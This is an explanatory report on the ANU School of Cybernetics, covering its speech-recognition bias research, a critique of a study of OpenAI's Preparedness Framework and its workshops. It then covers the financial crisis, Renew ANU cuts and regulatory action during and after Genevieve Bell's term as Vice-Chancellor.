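When the head of Canberra's government gave a press conference, the live captions turned "Canberrans" into "Ken Behrens", the name of a wildlife photographer in Madagascar. In the ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2025), Kathy Reid explains that the photographer's name was more common in the software's training data. Modern speech recognition predicts the most likely words for a sound, so it tends to do badly with words and voices that were rare in its training data. Reid was in the institute's first master's cohort and had worked for a voice-assistant company whose product often failed to wake for her because its developers had trained it on deeper, male voices.

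She studies why developers do not catch such failures earlier. In *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or something close to it, and compared the documentation of nine voice datasets. They called current practice "inchoate, inadequate and incommensurate". The documentation often lacked what developers needed, and developers could not readily compare datasets. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common each problem is, but the comparison of documentation supports what the interviewees said.

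A second study looked at how speakers describe their own accents. Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, used to have contributors choose their accent from a fixed list, and in 2022 began letting them write their own descriptions. In *Common Voice and Accent Choice* (2023), Reid and Williams took 14,822 accent entries from its English data, merged the duplicates and split the compound ones. For example, they split "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" into a place, a named accent and a measure of strength. This left 164 distinct accents, of which only 16 came from the old list. About two-thirds referred to places, and the rest to things such as a speaker's first language, formality or vocal quality.

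Labels matter because an average error rate can hide a group of speakers for whom a system works badly. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent for 90 of 100 speakers labelled "Australian English" and 30 per cent for the other ten. The average is 7.5 per cent, which looks tolerable, and a developer with only that label cannot identify the ten speakers with the higher rate. This is a good problem for cybernetics because developers cannot correct an error that is missing from their feedback.

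Reid then used her accent labels to test OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, which the company had evaluated by language but not by accent. Whisper did poorly on Scottish English and many Asian accents. She suspects that its training data contained little of either, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough for her to check.

This work has the clearest path to a better product of all the School's work on AI. Reid and Williams published their code, and Reid now works on Common Voice as an engineer at the Mozilla Foundation. In 2026 she gave a conference talk titled *Make Whisper speak Australian with Mozilla Data Collective speech datasets*. The methods are standard in social research and data science, but Reid credits cybernetics with making her look into the technology's history and the causes of its failures.

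### A test of OpenAI's safety policy

The School's most direct contribution on advanced AI is a study that Daniell and Lorenn Ruster wrote with researchers from elsewhere at ANU and from other institutions. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's policy for models that could cause severe harm, to determine which risks the policy covers and what it requires anyone to do about them. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

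For the first question, Coggins and colleagues compared the policy with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For the second, they used affordance theory, which studies how objects make some actions easier than others. For example, a sign can request that drivers slow down, a speed bump discourages speeding, and a locked gate refuses entry. They sorted the policy's clauses by whether each one requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows something, and only clauses that demand or refuse cannot be worked around.

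They found that the policy prioritizes testing for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. By their count, this leaves 21 of the 24 categories without priority. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's chief executive may reject its advice or decide without it. OpenAI had also dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels from the policy, and the study concludes that this encourages the release of models with a medium capability for severe harm.

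The finding about the chief executive is solid because the policy states it outright. The headline claim, that the policy demands nothing, is less informative. One of the study's reasons is that the policy is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No written policy could pass that test, so the test cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. The study also applies this test inconsistently, since it classifies one clause as a refusal, which a PDF should be equally unable to enforce. Many of the 21 categories, such as toxic content and environmental harm, are outside the policy's scope, and Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tests for some of them elsewhere.

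The study also has a factual problem. It doubts the independence of the board's safety committee because the chief executive, Sam Altman, "currently co-leads" it, citing the May 2024 announcement that created the committee. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI reorganised it under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.

Even so, it is worth asking what a company has committed itself to, and the method would be easy to repeat on other companies' policies. A peer-reviewed version appeared in June 2026 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

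### Dice, paper and public advice

The School reaches many more people through workshops. In *My First LLM*, participants build a language model from paper grids and dice, according to the School's *Cybernetic Studio*. The simplest model records how often each word follows another. If "cat" follows "the" twice in a text and "mat" follows it once, a participant who has just written "the" rolls a die and writes "cat" on a one to four or "mat" on a five or six. The participant then moves to the row for the new word and rolls again.

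Teachers, school students, public servants and visitors to the SXSW festival in Sydney took part in 2025, and the School ran a session for political scientists in June 2026. The exercise is a very good way to show that a model generates text from probabilities, and why the same prompt can give different answers. But a table of word pairs uses only the last word to choose the next one. Someone who leaves thinking ChatGPT is a larger version of the same table will not understand how current models write working software or prove theorems, and may underestimate them.

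Another project, *PANIC!*, connects generative AI models in a loop, so each model's output becomes the next one's input, and records how the meaning drifts. It is probably the School's most literally cybernetic work with AI. Its code and data are public.

Professor Angie Abdilla contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The ANU School of Cybernetics says she worked with over 100 writers from 30 countries, but does not specify which part was hers. On Australian policy, the School has worked with public servants on the future of the public service and hosted a roundtable with the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. ANU's research portal also lists a policy paper and public submissions among Reid's work.

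Risks from advanced AI are therefore a small part of this work. Of the projects described here, only the OpenAI study is wholly about them. The 2023 government report and Abdilla's contribution are partly about them, and the rest concern design, culture, fairness and public understanding. Similarly, of ten items posted on the School's news page between June and November 2026, three were mainly about AI. Two covered workshops that explain language models, and one covered how Australians use AI. That is a surprisingly small share for a school descended from an institute that promised to bring AI safely to scale, though biased speech recognition is also a safety problem if it stops someone reaching a hospital.

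### How much research, and who pays for it

The School's staff and students have published at major computing conferences, including FAccT and, in 2022, CHI. The School also lists a 2026 article on technology foresight in *Technology in Society* and a *Lancet* journal article on adolescent health from a large international collaboration. These publications weaken the case of the academics who questioned the School's intellectual value in Woroni, if they meant that it does no research.

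The charge is stronger if it is about how much of this work is original research on the School's main subject. Much of its best-known output is commissioned reports, exhibitions and talks. ANU counts Bell's Garran Oration as a research output and credits it with constructing "new methodologies and understandings". That description is generous, because the lecture mostly argues for an old approach. Nobody seems to have published a count of papers per researcher that would allow a fair comparison with other schools.

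The School produced its first PhD theses in 2025, and two students passed that year. Reid (2026) announced in January that she had defended hers after "a long six years". This was a slow start, though new departments usually take years to produce their first doctorates.

Some of the funding is competitive. Chris Danta, a professor at the School, holds a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council, and Daniell is one of 13 co-investigators on ANU's part of a ten-year water research programme. In 2022 Australia's defence science agency funded a project on understanding complexity, and the Menzies Foundation supported a report on leadership.

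In 2022, 69 senior partners from the consultancy KPMG attended a pilot cybernetics "bootcamp", and the School held some of its workshops on the metaverse at Meta's Sydney headquarters. That May, Bell and Andrew Meares began fieldwork on the Overland Telegraph, the nineteenth-century line across Australia, which the School studies as an early cybernetic system.

Companies can now partner with the School's Cybernetic Studio for A$25,000 to A$150,000, which they can give as a tax-deductible gift. At the top level, partners work with staff on a major project and "help shape the Studio's research directions". The Studio names AI and global technology firms among the partners it wants, so a company could pay to influence research on its own industry. The OpenAI study declared no funding.

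## Genevieve Bell's term as Vice-Chancellor and its aftermath, 2024 to 2026

In September 2023 ANU announced that Bell would be its 13th Vice-Chancellor and the first woman in the job. On 1 January 2024 she succeeded Brian Schmidt, who had brought her to ANU from Intel. She had been interim dean of the university's engineering and computing college in 2022. In its announcement, ANU praised the School of Cybernetics for its new kinds of teaching and its partnerships with government and business, and did not mention AI. The disputes during her term were about money and whether staff could believe what the university told them about it, not about AI.

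### The finances Bell inherited

The fullest account of ANU's financial problems is a report that the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), the federal government's auditor, published in June 2026, after a draft had reached the press in March. The problems began well before Bell's term. In 2018 the university's Council decided to limit student numbers, and the next year ANU began closing the preparatory courses that had supplied more than a third of its new international students. The pandemic then closed the borders, and in 2020 enrolments fell by the equivalent of 2,380 full-time students, about three times the reduction the Council had planned to reach by 2022.

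ANU paused hiring and travel, but those savings were temporary. Between 2021 and 2024 its academic staff grew by 7 per cent and its professional staff by 21 per cent, while student numbers fell. The university had planned to break even by 2024 but later moved the date to 2026.

On 20 August 2024 Bell said publicly that ANU was spending more each week than it brought in. Whether that was true depended on the measure. The audited accounts for 2024 showed a surplus of A$87 million, while ANU's own "underlying" result was a deficit of A$145 million. The figures in ANAO's report show how ANU got from one to the other:

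| 2024 | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Audited net result | 87.1 |
| Investment income, less related expenses | −170.5 |
| One-off items, mainly insurance income | −41.7 |
| Donations | −16.6 |
| Specific-purpose funds | −3.2 |
| Underlying result | −144.9 |

There are good reasons to leave out investment returns, which swung from a gain of A$234 million in 2019 to a loss of A$44 million in 2022, and ANU holds much of the money for pensions and scholarships. But *ANU Debt Down On Stable Income*, from the higher-education news site Future Campus, reports that critics on campus argued throughout 2025 that the headline surplus showed the cuts were unnecessary. ANU replied that universities commonly use underlying results, which is a reasonable defence of the idea. However, ANAO found that ANU had no written method for calculating its version and no approved basis for deciding what counted as a one-off.

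The underlying result fairly measures whether teaching and research pay for themselves, but because it excludes what a university owns, it is a poor guide to how quickly the university has to act. At the end of 2024, ANU had about A$460 million in investments not set aside for any particular purpose.

### How the target reached A$250 million

In June 2024, Council members discussed a "multi-year journey" back to surplus, which would include testing different scenarios and gaining staff support. Two months later, they approved a plan to return to surplus much faster.

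In the ANAO's account, the Council's finance committee heard in July that ANU needed an operating margin of at least 5 per cent to keep its AA+ credit rating. That meant a surplus of A$67 million on forecast revenue of A$1.343 billion. On 9 August Bell proposed cutting yearly costs by A$200 million by the end of 2025, based on a projected deficit of A$202 million for 2024. The Council raised the proposed cut to A$250 million.

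On those numbers, Bell's proposal would have roughly balanced the budget. The Council's larger target would have produced a surplus of A$48 million, a margin of 3.6 per cent, which was still short of the 5 per cent it was based on. The 5 per cent figure was itself doubtful, because the ratings agency S&P does not require a fixed margin and had kept ANU at AA+ since 2020. The underlying deficit for 2024 was also A$57 million smaller than projected, though this comparison is rough because ANU often did not specify in its papers which measure it was using.

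Bell's proposal had no detailed costings to show where the savings would come from. One Council member later told the auditors that the target was about the right size but "aspirational". The minutes record that the Council endorsed the proposal, but they don't include a vote count.

ANU announced the plan as Renew ANU in October 2024. It aimed to cut costs by A$250 million by January 2026, with A$100 million coming from staff costs and A$150 million from other costs. The total equalled 16.5 per cent of the university's spending in 2024. The plan also cut the number of colleges from seven to six by abolishing the College of Health and Medicine, and renamed three others. The College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics, which housed Bell's School, became the College of Systems and Society. The new name closely matches what Bell thought engineers should study, and is probably the most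 visible effect of her ideas on the university's structure.

By December 2024 the consultancy Nous and an internal taskforce had found possible savings of A$133 million, little more than half the target. These included A$85 million from staff costs, but only A$48 million of the A$150 million that ANU expected to save on everything else. The university did not change the target or the deadline until October 2025, after Bell had left.

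This record is odd for a Vice-Chancellor who had founded a school of cybernetics. The ANAO also criticised how Renew ANU went ahead without an analysis of its effect on the university's purpose or meaningful consultation with affected staff and students. The Council shares the blame because it could have asked for both.

### Objections from staff and from inside the Council

ANU asked its staff to give up a scheduled pay rise to help the budget, and 88 per cent of those who voted refused. Union members also passed a vote of no confidence (InDaily SA, *Uni appoints new chancellor after Julie Bishop's tumultuous term*, 2026).

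Some Council members also had doubts. According to the ANAO, several emailed Bell and the Chancellor, Julie Bishop, between December 2024 and July 2025 to ask for a risk assessment, the data behind the changes and a review of their effects. Two members resigned after raising concerns. At the July 2025 meeting a member moved to pause Renew ANU, but the Council did not vote on the motion. Bishop told the meeting that some members were absent, that the university needed advice from the regulator, TEQSA, and that the programme was by then an operational matter outside the Council's direct remit. The Council did not consider TEQSA's advice at its next meeting.

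In ANU's staff surveys, the share of people who felt they could disagree without fear of negative consequences fell from 60 per cent in March 2023 to 38 per cent in November 2025. Bell is not responsible for all of that fall, because the first survey took place before her term began and the second after it ended. But it is a bad sign for any large change, since managers need staff to tell them what is going wrong.

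Bell's side had an argument for moving quickly that deserves more attention than it got. ANU had set yearly efficiency targets since its 2022 budget, but by June 2024 the Council was hearing that the university's financial controls had not yet meaningfully changed the results. Another round of gentle targets might well have failed in the same way. In a self-assurance report for TEQSA released in August 2025, ANU described itself as "at a critical point in its history" and the changes as necessary. It said it was trying to follow its workplace agreement and good practice on risks to staff wellbeing when making them.

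By February 2026, ANU had reported salary savings of A$74.8 million a year. Redundancies had cost A$34.7 million and advice from Nous another A$1.2 million, so the savings would cover both in about six months. ANU's staff costs in 2025 were A$856 million for 4,644 full-time-equivalent employees, or about A$184,000 each. If the people who left cost the average, the savings represent roughly 400 full-time jobs.

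Not all of those people were forced out. The university said in its *FAQs* (2025), dated 22 September, that voluntary redundancies, retirements and unfilled vacancies had removed the need for compulsory redundancies under the proposals still open. They remained possible in areas with approved plans, such as information technology. The College of Systems and Society was one of four colleges that expected to meet their 2025 targets without a formal restructure, although its School of Cybernetics had already lost staff.

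### The Intel role

Bell kept a paid role at Intel after becoming Vice-Chancellor, until November 2024. The press reported on the role around the end of that year, when ANU was cutting jobs and had recently asked staff to forgo a pay rise. The Chancellor and Pro-Chancellor replied for the university in *Statement from Chancellor and Pro-Chancellor on Vice-Chancellor Bell's former role with Intel* (Bishop and Kitchen, 2025). They said that the work and the pay were limited, that Bell had disclosed the role since joining ANU in 2017, and that the committee that unanimously recommended her as Vice-Chancellor had considered it.

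That is a good answer to any suggestion that Bell hid the job from her employer. Bishop and Kitchen also called the role "well known and celebrated", which is less convincing. When ANU announced her appointment, it said she would leave the board of the Commonwealth Bank but presented Intel as an earlier stage of her career. Staff who relied on the announcement would not have known that she still worked at Intel.

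### Resignation

TEQSA opened a formal assessment of ANU's compliance with national standards at the end of June 2025. It wrote to Bell in its *Notice of Compliance Assessment* (2025) that it "continues to be concerned" about the risks. A Senate committee hearing on 12 August raised further questions about the university's governance. The press then reported that five of the six college deans had withdrawn their confidence in Bell.

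Bell resigned on 11 September 2025, after 20 months in office. *Message from the Chancellor* (Bishop, 2025), sent to staff and students, included a statement in which Bell wrote that she wanted ANU to thrive and didn't "want to stand in the way of that". She planned to take leave and then return to the School as a Distinguished Professor.

Only the Council could dismiss a Vice-Chancellor, and no outside authority could direct the Council. Much of the opposition to Bell came from people who worked for her, and by September she seems to have lost the support she needed to carry out a plan of this size. Her departure can still be seen as the result of political pressure, since senators and a regulator were both examining the university and neither had made a finding of misconduct against her. Bishop made a related complaint when she herself resigned the following May, blaming "unprecedented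 and coordinated interference" by TEQSA, according to The Nightly.

### What the auditors concluded

The ANAO's main finding was that the Council had approved the A$250 million target without clear evidence that it was needed, achievable, urgent or likely to have the intended effect. Government grants and student fees had not covered the university's costs since 2018, and in most years since 2020 they had fallen short by about a quarter. The auditors accepted that ANU's finances had gradually deteriorated, but not that this called for urgent action on such a scale. The Council could have considered smaller cuts over a longer period, together with borrowing, new revenue or some use of its investments.

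Renew ANU also dealt with only one part of the problem, overspending. Cutting staff does not correct ANU's forecasts of international student numbers, which had repeatedly been wrong, or reduce its reliance on students from China. In 2025 two-thirds of ANU's international students came from China, compared with less than a third across Australian higher education.

The Council accepted all three of the ANAO's recommendations but rejected the charge that it had not understood the problem. It replied that the scale of the problem was clear by mid-2024 and that members had refined the analysis over many meetings. The auditors answered that 22 members had joined or left the Council between October 2023 and October 2025, so nobody could assume that those voting remembered what earlier meetings had heard. This is a strong reply, because even a new member can check a written business case.

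The ANAO mainly criticised the Council, which was legally responsible. Bell shares that responsibility because she was a member of the Council and had brought the proposal, but the Council added A$50 million to her figure.

Events since Bell left support her diagnosis of ANU's finances more than her plan to fix them. In October 2025 the Council replaced the A$250 million target with a promise to break even on the underlying measure in 2026. By January 2026 a draft budget had moved the break-even date to 2027. According to Future Campus' *TEQSA Takes The Reins At ANU* (2026), management had given up on a balanced 2026 budget by July because student recruitment fell short and the university spent more on priorities such as compliance and student support. Future Campus argues that the campaign against Bell was based on a belief that the finances were sound. If so, her opponents were too optimistic.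 However, the audited surplus of A$116 million for 2025 suggests that ANU had more time to fix its finances than Renew ANU allowed.

### The promotion case

In January 2026 ANU suspended Bell over allegations about a professorial promotion in the School of Cybernetics. On 25 March an independent investigator, Jane den Hollander, reportedly found that none of the three allegations was substantiated. ANU reinstated Bell, though reports differ on the date. The Council received the investigator's report in June, but ANU has not released it. It is not publicly clear whether the Council took further action.

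### The regulator steps in

Rebekah Brown, the provost, became interim Vice-Chancellor when Bell resigned. Future Campus' *Brown settles in at ANU amid ongoing critique of Council* (2025) reported that within days she had committed to staying until at least the end of 2026. Bishop remained Chancellor until 7 May 2026, and four other Council members resigned within a week of her. In June, Brown told a Senate committee that the damage to ANU's reputation from Bishop's time as Chancellor was in the order of A$100 million. That figure can only be a rough guess, since nobody can observe how many students and donors would otherwise have come.

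In April, TEQSA (2026) had accepted an undertaking from ANU that a selection panel with an independent majority would recommend Bishop's successor, although the Council would still make the appointment. The Council chose Gordon de Brouwer, an economist and former head of several government departments and agencies, who became Chancellor in August.

In early September TEQSA finished its 14-month assessment and placed conditions on ANU's registration as a university. Times Higher Education's *Conditions placed on Australian National University registration* (2026) reports that the regulator found ANU did not meet several national standards, and listed concerns including strategic planning, conflicts of interest, risk management and record-keeping. ANU remains registered, but the conditions will stay on its record for three years. It has two years to complete a programme to strengthen its governance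 under experts whom TEQSA must approve. The experts will attend most Council meetings for at least a year, and ANU must report on its progress every six months.

The programme must produce a plan for financial sustainability and a commitment to consult people meaningfully before any major restructure. Council members had discussed a similar plan and commitment in June 2024, before they approved Renew ANU.

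TEQSA has imposed conditions on the registration of two other Australian universities since 2019, Murdoch and Charles Sturt, over their treatment or teaching of international students. It later lifted them, which leaves ANU as the only public university with conditions in force. Lachlan Clohesy, the union's secretary in Canberra, largely blamed the leadership of Bishop and Bell. ANU said it had already begun the work TEQSA wanted. The federal government is also consulting on changes to the law that governs the university, including how it makes appointments.

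ANU was still looking for a permanent Vice-Chancellor in September 2026 and does not appear to have announced one since. Future Campus doubted that anyone would want the job until the outside experts had decided what needed fixing.
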